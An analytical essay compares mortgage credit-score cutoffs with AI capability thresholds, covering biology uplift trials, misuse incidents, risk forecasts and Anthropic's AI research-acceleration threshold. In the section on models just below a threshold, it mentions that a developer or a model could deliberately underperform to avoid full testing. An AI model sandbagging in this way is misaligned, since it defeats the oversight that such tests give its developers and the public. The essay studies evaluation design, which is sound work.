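After 300 trials without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is at most about 1% per trial. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a catastrophe. If each trial is a year with advanced AI in the world, reaching the 1% bound will take 300 years.

A clean record of any length leaves open the possibility of about three catastrophes in the next period of the same length. This holds whether the record is counted in years or conversations. A popular model quickly reaches a billion conversations, and if none of them leads to a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk is 3 in a billion per conversation. At that rate, the next billion would produce about three catastrophes.

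Even this overstates the evidence, because deployments aren't independent trials. Every copy of a model has the same abilities and much the same safeguards, so a method that gets past the safeguards on one copy works on all of them. If 300 companies deploy the same five models, the evidence may be closer to that from five trials than from 300, and five clean trials give an upper bound on the rate of 45%. New models also replace older ones every few months, with different abilities. And an attack may take years to prepare, so some relevant outcomes may not have happened yet.

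Safeguards create a problem much like that of the refused applicants. When a filter blocks a dangerous request, nobody learns what the person would have done with the answer. Suppose the filter stops 99% of the help that would otherwise lead to disaster. Running 30,000 independent trials without a disaster then bounds the risk at 1 in 10,000 with the filter, but only at 1 in 100 without it. The second bound applies if someone steals the model or gets around the filter, and it depends on the 99% being right.

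A bank can check its credit scores by lending to a random sample of people it would have refused and seeing whether they repay. No responsible developer would check a capability score the same way, because that would mean giving a random sample of the public an unrestricted model to see whether anyone builds a weapon.

### Trials with harmless tasks

A developer can, however, give volunteers an unrestricted model and set them harmless tasks that need the same skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a fully equipped lab for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic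 and Google DeepMind without the usual safety filters.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result surprised many experts, because the models had done so well on written tests. According to a post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026), OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial was a rare chance to compare an AI test score with a later outcome, though only an intermediate one, and the novices achieved less than the scores had suggested.

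But nine successes are very few. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 250 people in each group. On the individual tasks, where more people succeeded, the group with AI usually did a little better. In the cell task, for example, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates of 69% with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a doubling.

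The finding is also partly out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Much of the trouble came before the hands-on work, in choices where a chatbot should be useful. The original analysis had pointed to a lack of manual skill, because it counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials and only 12 of them finished the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The 2025 models had often given bad advice about these choices, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

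A developer that relied on the 2025 result today would be like a lender using a model fitted to loans from 2000. The trial measured a real relationship, but that relationship has probably changed since.

Trials without a laboratory are quicker, and their results vary. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet, and better than experts. The study was small, with 10 people on the written tasks and 47 on the programming tasks.

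*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for imaginary attacks, some with only a search engine and some with a model's help, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which people had used the model. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, but the study confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only in the radiological ones. Someone who had graded the model's answers without a comparison group would have warned of danger in all four areas.

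These studies measure different things, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their estimates directly. A good written plan may fail in the laboratory, and someone whose experiment failed may have needed only one more attempt. None of the trials observed an attack, so anyone using the results must still judge how far success at the task would carry over to a real attack.

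### Incidents that somebody noticed

Records of misuse are closer to the outcome itself. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations within a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. Later, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. In biology, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic published in September 2026, of scientists who had used Claude for potentially dangerous research.

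Such cases can prove that a kind of misuse is possible. The extortion case is stronger evidence than any benchmark that AI can help an unskilled criminal break into real companies. But these cases are much weaker evidence of how often misuse happens. A bank knows about every default because the borrower owes it money, while an AI company knows only about the misuse it detects. Five cases could be all there were or a small fraction, and a rise to ten the next year could mean more misuse or better monitoring. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer sees none of the misuse.

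Incident records are most useful for frequent, moderate harms. Online fraud and break-ins happen every day, so an evaluator could check whether models with higher cybersecurity scores are used in more of them. That would test how well the scores predict ordinary crime, but not how well they predict a rare attack that shuts down a power grid.

### Forecasts in place of outcomes

Where there are no outcomes to check against, researchers can ask experts and forecasters for estimates. In July 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of specialists at troubleshooting virology problems. The Forecasting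 Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that the risk would fall back close to its original level if the leading models were both kept proprietary and protected against misuse, and companies that sell synthetic DNA were made to screen their customers and orders.

A fivefold rise in risk, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, would be hard to confirm from experience. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower estimate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would do little to show which estimate was right.

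Forecasters can be tested on questions whose answers become known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts of the Active Site trial with its results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, came closer than specialists in biosecurity and virology. Their accuracy is some reason to trust them on the next trial, but a weaker reason to trust them on epidemics. After learning the results and one another's forecasts, most participants lowered their estimates of the risk slightly, and their estimates moved closer together. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the participants had all just seen the same study.

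*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how a trial result might be converted into an estimate of risk. If AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty.

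### A network of guesses

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to make such estimates more systematic. These are diagrams of linked variables, where each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the others change accordingly.

Suppose ten groups a year try to break into a power company. Each succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 4% of the time with it, and half of them get a model to help. The average chance of success per group is then 2.5%, and the chance of at least one break-in a year is 22%, compared with 10% if nobody had AI. If a trial shows that AI raises the success rate only to 1.4%, the yearly risk falls to 11%, so the trial result matters a great deal for this company.

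The number of groups matters just as much. If two groups try instead of ten, the original 22% becomes 5%. No test of an AI model can establish how many people want to attack a power company. The network lets a critic see this assumption and argue with it, whereas a committee's overall judgment may hide it. But the result of the calculation is still unverified if the guesses behind it are, even if they are consistent with each other.

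Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing but do not propose a definite threshold. Phishing is a sensible place to start because it is common enough for someone to compare the Bayesian network's predictions with what happens. They also surveyed the cybersecurity thresholds in companies' frameworks and found that many were only weakly connected to evidence. A Bayesian network would help with this problem mainly by identifying which evidence is missing.

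### Whether developers stop looking too

Subprime lenders stopped collecting information that investors could not see. An AI developer is in a similar position, since the public bears much of the risk and sees mainly what the company's framework and safety reports cover. If low scores on automated tests are enough to conclude that a model is below a capability threshold, as they can be under OpenAI's framework, the developer has little commercial reason to pay for a trial that might show otherwise.

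No published study seems to have tested whether developers behave this way, and the indirect evidence is mixed. According to METR's post, companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but a rigorous trial takes much longer. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. METR's post suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quick tests still mean what people think they do, much as lenders periodically compare expected and actual defaults.

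Some developers do collect more than quick test scores. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial, and Amazon took part in the study of attack plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether an early version of the company's Beam model gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection used the result as one input to its risk assessment under its framework, though it said the result was not statistically significant. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. The framework may have encouraged the company to gather this evidence, but a trial too small to give a clear answer is weak support for a release.

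The mortgage study suggests how to investigate the question properly. Rajan and colleagues could not observe loan officers' judgment, so they measured how well the reported numbers alone predicted interest rates. A researcher could collect developers' safety reports over several years and measure how well the automated test scores alone predict each decision about a capability threshold. If the scores came to predict the decisions almost perfectly, while trials and expert findings made less and less difference, that would suggest developers had stopped considering other evidence.

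## What a cutoff does to cases on either side of it

Borrowers with credit scores of 619 and 620 are about equally likely to repay. But for years, American mortgage lenders examined applicants at 619 more closely, and borrowers at 620 then defaulted more often than those at 619. A cutoff can therefore change what happens on either side of it, even when the score itself is sound. Economists still disagree about why the cutoff at 620 had this effect.

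### How 620 became a minimum and stopped being one

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies sponsored by the US government, are the country's largest buyers of home loans, so lenders follow their guidelines. In July 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders to add credit scores to their traditional review of borrowers' histories, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. Bubb and Kaufman quote its letter, which set three levels of review.

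| FICO score | What the lender had to do |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | A basic review, to confirm that the borrower was willing to repay |
| 620 to 660 | A comprehensive review of the whole credit history |
| Below 620 | A "particularly detailed" review, treating the score as a strong warning unless there were extenuating circumstances |

Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cutoffs, partly because lenders had begun to send it loans that Freddie Mac had rejected. Fannie Mae attributed about half of all defaults to loans with very low scores. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* reported that loans below 620 typically made up about 1% of a portfolio. Together, these figures would make a loan below 620 about 99 times as likely to default as any other loan.

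A score below 620 triggered closer scrutiny, which had a strong effect because lenders' contracts obliged them to follow the guidelines. Neither company refused to buy loans below that score, and Fannie Mae told lenders in 1997 that it set no minimum. Both companies also built the line into the software that most lenders used to assess applications. The software calculated risk as a smooth function of the score, then applied extra rules to anyone below 620. It had no "reject" result, but the extra rules made an applicant at 619 more likely to get a "refer" result, after which a loan officer might ask about savings or a recent loss of income, or arrange an interview.

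The 620 line became a deciding cutoff after the housing crash. Fannie Mae first set a minimum of 580 for most loans, as The Real Deal's *Fannie Mae tightens standards* reported in April 2008. In December 2009 it raised the minimum to 620, saying that borrowers below that score were generally nine times as likely as others to fall seriously behind, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Raises Minimum FICO Requirement*. That is far less than 99 times, and although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, the gap suggests that the line stayed at 620 while what it indicated about risk changed.

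On November 16, 2025, Fannie Mae removed the minimum credit score for new applications that go through its software. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Fannie Mae's software still applies a minimum, but *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the software now sets it using the company's own risk model, which also considers factors such as savings, debts and property type. Fannie Mae expected a "negligible" effect on the number of approvals.

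Some lenders expected a bigger effect. One said in National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* that the change would have a big impact on people with little or no credit history. The companies' regulator insisted that standards had not loosened, and said the wording had to change because the companies were moving beyond a single type of credit score. Fannie Mae is better placed than the lenders to predict the effect because it can run past applications through both rules, but its announcement gave no figures.

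Loans that staff assess by hand still need a score of at least 620, or 640 if the interest rate is adjustable, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026). What Fannie Mae charges for a loan also still depends partly on the score. For other applicants, a cutoff inside a private model has replaced the one they could look up.

### Comparing borrowers at 619 and 620

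Economists measure the effect of a cutoff with a method called regression discontinuity. They plot the default rate at each score, fit one curve to the scores below the cutoff and another to the scores above it, and measure the gap between the curves at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 620, for example, borrowers at 619 and 620 are nearly identical on average, so a sudden gap must come from something that changes at that point.

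The method works much like a randomized experiment, as long as borrowers can't precisely control which side of the cutoff they land on. To attribute the gap to one cause, researchers must also show that nothing else relevant changes at the cutoff. The dispute over 620 is about this second condition.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) blamed the ease of reselling loans. They argued that investors in subprime mortgages used a credit score of 620 as a rule-of-thumb cutoff and were more willing to buy loans to borrowers who scored above it. Lenders expecting to sell those loans would then have had less reason to investigate the borrowers, as in Rajan and colleagues' account of subprime lending.

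Keys and colleagues used more than a million subprime loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Among loans with little paperwork, there were on average about 110% more just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. The default rate 10 to 15 months later was also higher just above 620, by 2.3 percentage points for loans made in 2005 (when the average was 7.8%) and by 4.4 points for loans made in 2006 (when the average was 15.5%).

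Interest rates, down payments and neighborhood incomes were about the same on both sides of the cutoff. Keys and colleagues concluded that the difference in defaults came from what lenders had failed to find out. Loans with full paperwork fit this explanation. Their number roughly doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but defaults didn't jump there, presumably because the documents left less for a loan officer to discover.

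Bubb and Kaufman agree that lenders were less careful above 620, but think the lenders were following instructions from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. If so, defaults would jump at 620 even if loans on both sides were equally easy to sell. Keys and colleagues could not test this with their main data, which showed only loans that had been sold, not what share of all loans lenders sold. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept. They counted a borrower as in default if a payment became at least 61 days late in the first three years.

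| Loans made in 2003–2007 | Jump in default rate (percentage points) | Change in share of loans sold (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard size, at 620 | 3.3 | −0.6 |
| Standard size, at 660 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Jumbo, at 620 | 3.4 | +2.0 |
| Jumbo, at 660 | 3.2 | No significant change |

Jumbo loans are those too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. In three of the four rows, defaults rose at the cutoff even though loans did not become easier to sell there. The pattern also continued after the private market for mortgage securities shrank from $1,191 billion of new issues in 2005 to $58 billion in 2008. In 2008 and 2009, lenders still made many more loans just above scores of 620 and 660 than just below them.

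### The replies

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defended the resale explanation for subprime loans with little paperwork. A later chapter, *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013), summarizes their argument that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed loans meant for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans meant for private investors. In the private market alone, low-paperwork loans just above 620 were more likely to sell than those just below, and sold more than a month sooner. One subprime lender had more self-employed borrowers just above the line than just below it, and never passed this information on to investors.

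Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They found that the two markets overlapped: 18% of standard-size loans had belonged at different times to both kinds of buyer. Even among loans that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a related federal agency had bought, the default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points at a score of 620, from 16.8%. The Keys team had found no jump in such loans, but Bubb and Kaufman could not reproduce that result and did not receive the code when they asked for it.

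They also objected to studying only low-paperwork loans, because the amount of paperwork a lender demands is part of how it screens borrowers. Just above 620, 30% of low-paperwork loans defaulted, compared with 26% of fully documented ones. Just below 620, low-paperwork loans defaulted less often than fully documented ones, at 22% compared with 25%. Different kinds of borrowers were apparently choosing to skip the paperwork on each side of the cutoff, which would distort a comparison based on those loans alone.

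Their most persuasive objection is that the increase in loan sales was too small to explain the increase in defaults. In one lender's data, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 points at a credit score of 620, from a base of more than 90%, while the default rate rose by about 10 points from a base of 12%. It is hard to believe that a lender would let its default rate nearly double to sell about two more loans in every hundred.

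Laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey offered another test. Keys and colleagues reasoned that these laws made subprime loans harder to resell until the states weakened the laws. The jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95% while the laws were in force and returned soon after. But the defaults do not fit the theory, which predicts more defaults just above 620 than just below it without the laws, and no difference with them. Keys and colleagues found no difference without the laws and fewer defaults just above 620 with them. The laws also restricted risky loans directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state.

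Bubb and Kaufman explain the line itself better, because easier resale cannot readily account for the jumps at 660 or for those that remained after private investors had left the market. Resale may still have weakened screening among the riskiest loans, and Rajan and colleagues' findings on subprime lending do not depend on the 620 line. In both accounts, lenders checked less carefully above the line and more of the loans there failed, which is the important point for anyone designing a threshold.

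### Why a careful lender would draw a line

Bubb and Kaufman also built a small mathematical model of why lenders would use such a line. A close review has a fixed cost, because an interview takes about as long whoever the applicant is. Let x be an applicant's chance of repaying, c the cost of a review as a share of the loan, and s the chance that a review exposes a person who would default. For simplicity, borrowers who default repay nothing. A review then saves the lender s × (1 − x) of the loan on average, so it is worth doing when

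s × (1 − x) > c, which means x < 1 − c / s

Suppose a review of a $100,000 loan costs $1,000 and identifies half of future defaulters. Then c is 0.01, s is 0.5, and the line is at a 98% chance of repaying. A review prevents $1,500 in losses on average for an applicant with a 97% chance, but only $500, less than the review costs, for one with a 99% chance.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants just below the line would default. The reviews catch 10 of them, so the lender makes 990 loans and about 1% fail. Just above the line, it lends to all 1,000 applicants without review, and 2% fail. The default rate roughly doubles at the line even though the applicants are equally risky. Reviewing the second thousand would have cost $1 million and saved $1 million, so the lender made no mistake by skipping those reviews.

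The model also has a lower line, at (1 − s + c) / (R − s), where R is the most a borrower would agree to repay for each dollar lent. If R is 1.2, the line is at about 73%. The lender refuses applicants below 73% without a review, reviews those between 73% and 98%, and approves the rest without a review. So a single policy contains both a deciding cutoff and a scrutiny trigger.

Closer review below 620 explains the jump in defaults better than the jump in lending. Among standard-size loans, the default rate rose from 23.2% to 26.5% at 620. Catching about 16% of future defaulters would produce that difference but reduce the number of loans by only about 4%. The number of jumbo loans, however, rose from 1,530 at a score of 619 to 3,238 at 620. Close review must also have turned away many people who would have repaid, or else lenders and borrowers avoided it. Bubb and Kaufman noticed unusually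 many loans at exactly 620 and 660 in 2008 and 2009, and suggest that some people waited to apply until their scores reached the cutoff.

### Just short of an AI threshold

Nobody has measured this effect in AI, so applying it there is an inference from lending. An AI model gets closer checks when it scores above the line, the reverse of lending, so undetected danger may be greatest just below the line.

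Suppose a developer gives full testing to any model that scores at least 50 on a quick biology test, and that models scoring close to 50 have a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. Full testing finds 80% of the dangerous ones. Of 100 models just above the line, 10 are dangerous and 2 of those go undetected. Of 100 models just below it, 10 are dangerous and all 10 go undetected. Models that narrowly avoid full testing are therefore five times as likely to have an undetected dangerous ability, even if everybody is honest. Deliberate underperformance would make this worse, since a developer or model trying to avoid full testing has no reason to push the score below 49.

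Bubb and Kaufman's formula also suggests where the line should be. The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory cost $1.9 million. If such a trial exposed half of all dangerous models, and each undetected one did $1 billion of harm on average, it would be worth running whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.38%. But for a developer that expected to bear only 1% of the harm, or $10 million per model, the trial would be worth running only above 38%. If the trial delayed a release, both figures would be higher. A company that chooses its own trigger for closer testing is therefore likely to set it higher than is best for the public, even if it estimates the danger correctly.

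### The 43% debt limit

Another American mortgage rule shows how people adjust their business to a cutoff. From January 2014, lenders had legal protection for "qualified mortgages". With some exceptions, a loan qualified only if the borrower's monthly debt payments were no more than 43% of income. Loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy were exempt, so the limit mainly affected jumbo loans. A lender could still make a loan at 44%, but the borrower might later sue, arguing that the lender had not properly checked their ability to repay.

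DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, found that interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. But 15% of the affected lending disappeared, and 20% of the remaining borrowers took on less debt. That left about 68 of every 100 loans that would have been over the limit going ahead at a slightly higher rate. Lenders had evidently done more than charge extra for the legal risk, and many had stopped making such loans.

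The benefit was small by comparison. DeFusco and colleagues estimated that the same reduction in debt would have lowered defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. A family that earns $20,000 a month and owes $8,700 in monthly debt payments has a debt-to-income ratio of 43.5%. If it borrows a little less and its payments fall to $8,600, the ratio is 43% and the lender is protected, but the family is hardly any safer.

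In December 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau replaced the limit with a price test, which became compulsory in October 2022. Most larger loans now pass if their annual rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate for low-risk borrowers. The lender must still consider the borrower's debts and income, but no fixed ratio applies. A price test is attractive because the price can reflect everything the lender knows about a borrower.

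A loan's price can also reflect what the lender has overlooked. Bubb and Kaufman found that at a credit score of 620, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points while interest rates rose by about 0.06. Lenders had charged almost nothing for the risk they created by looking less closely, so a price test would have missed it. The new rule also has a cutoff, and a lender just over the limit can trim the rate to get under it.

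### Staying under a compute threshold

AI developers could adjust their training in a similar way. The 120-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was just over the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. If its developer used 10% less training text, the total would fall to 9.7 × 10^24, and the model would probably be almost as capable.

No published study seems to show that developers keep their models just under a computation threshold. The obvious test would be to count the models just below and just above the line, as economists did with mortgages. But there are few large models, and many companies do not disclose how much computation they used. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and a cluster just under the threshold would not be visible. The leading companies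 also have little to gain from staying under the line, since they already have models far above it. The temptation is greatest for a smaller company whose best model would be its first to cross.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 chip reached 600, so the company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip that ran at 400. A year later, the government dropped data speed from the rule and set limits on total processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area, which covered the A800. The episode shows how quickly an AI company can redesign a product to fall below a cutoff when a large market depends on it, though it does not prove that developers would shrink their training runs for the same reason.

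### Tiers, margins and several tests

Risk usually changes more gradually than treatment does. Fannie Mae's *Another Step to Unlock Homeownership for Underserved Borrowers* analyzed 483,302 past loans to pairs of borrowers in which at least one person scored below 620, and compared how often loans fell 90 days or more behind at different average scores for the pair.

| Average score of the two borrowers | Serious delinquency, relative to pairs averaging below 620 |
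|---|---|
| Below 620 | 100% |
| 620–639 | 85% |
| 640–659 | 64% |
| 660–679 | 46% |
| 680 and above | 37% |

Borrowers' underlying risk doesn't change sharply at a score of 620, which is an argument for graded tiers, in which scrutiny increases in steps as risk does. Freddie Mac's 1995 letter had three tiers, and Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels add a lower step to its AI framework. Smaller steps mean smaller changes in treatment, but each step still has a cutoff, and defaults jumped at 660 as well as at 620.

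An evaluator could make the cutoff less abrupt by increasing testing effort gradually with the score. A loan officer either holds an interview or doesn't, but AI testers can add attempts, tools and expert hours a few at a time. They could also give full testing to a random share of low-scoring models. In the biology example, testing half of the models just below the line would cut the number of undetected dangers from 10 to 6. Random checks would also show how often low-scoring models are dangerous. Such checks deter less when a company releases only three or four major models a year, because a company with a one-in-ten chance of a check on each model might not be checked for several years.

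A safety margin allows for measurement error. Suppose danger begins at a true score of 60, and test results typically vary by about 5 points either way (one standard deviation). A model exactly at the danger point would miss the extra testing half the time if the line were at 60, but only about 2% of the time if it were at 50. However, half of all models with a true score of 50 would also go through the extra testing. Developers could still aim for 49, but a model that scored near the line without such targeting would be less dangerous than one near a line at 60.

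Using several tests makes it harder to game any one of them, but someone has to decide how to combine the results. Four independent tests that each catch 80% of dangerous models will together catch 99.8% if one alarm is enough, but only 41% if all four must raise an alarm. If each test also gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, the single-alarm rule will flag 34% of them. Fannie Mae faced the same choice with couples, and used to apply its minimum to the lower of the two borrowers' scores. It then switched to the average, which it found predicted better. Among the loans it studied, 51% fell below 620 by one method but not the other.

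All of these refinements give up some of the clarity of a single line. A published number is easy to enforce and easy for outsiders to check. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae could write 620 into contracts and software across the industry. Economists needed a line that was sharp, public and the same for everyone to discover that lenders were less careful above 620. Fannie Mae's minimum is now inside its own model, so outsiders will find that study much harder to repeat.

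For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to keep one low, published threshold at which developers must begin closer testing, and to vary the depth of testing on both sides of it. Decisions about safeguards could then draw on all the test results. Outsiders could still use the fixed threshold to look for suspicious clusters of models near it and for incidents involving models that scored just below it.

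## How Anthropic decided whether its AI research threshold had been met

In the autumn of 2026, the best public estimate was that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9. The threshold in the company's safety policy was 2, so the estimate fell just short, like a credit score of 619 when a mortgage lender requires 620. Anthropic declared the threshold met anyway, because of progress it expected but had not yet seen.

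Anthropic tracks the pace of its research because AI systems that speed up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards.

### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which mattered in 2026, is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. It has two conditions:

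- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this with the rate it would expect, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to other causes such as more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

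A footnote defines double the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. For example, if a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, it makes a ninefold gain. Two normal years would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve in one year.

One earlier version used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline and already counted projected as well as observed progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 clarified the definition in April, and version 3.4 states that the two meanings differ, since doubling the inputs to research does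 not necessarily double its results.

Anthropic described the April change as minor, but it may have determined whether the threshold was met. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was of equal quality, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, but if Kwa was right, Anthropic would have met a threshold based on productivity by the spring.

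### How a slope stands in for a pace

No test measures "aggregate capabilities" directly. The substitute is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Epoch AI's original index estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, using a formula of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

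Here a is how sharply a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above that level should score 73%, and one 20 points above it 88%. The calculation estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all known results. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models share tests with both.

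The next step is to plot the scores against time, fit one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divide the second slope by the first. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's AECI graph and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, and the threshold of double that rate was between 30 and 31, less than two points a year above the estimate. The graph also included two unreleased models that dprkay took to be variants of public ones, and their scores differed from those of the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points.

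The ratio of the slopes matches the policy's definition only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. That is uncertain, since METR's time-horizon scale turned out to have uneven units. AECI also mostly reflects tasks with clear answers. Models were much weaker at METR's tasks that required judgment, such as designing evaluations, so progress on AECI could double while progress on the rest of research did not.

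### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

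Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the public figures. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

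When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. It offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide. The choice of figure matters because version 3.4 does not specify whose models count. An earlier version referred to the world's most capable model, whoever made it.

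METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That easily satisfies the second condition, which requires only that a large contribution from AI be plausible, but it complicates the first. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.18 times the old rate without AI. The policy's baseline includes the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Compared with that rate, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic could have used METR's own figures to argue that it was well short of the threshold.

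### Other explanations for the steeper line

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the change. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were still too weak to explain that. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change in late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

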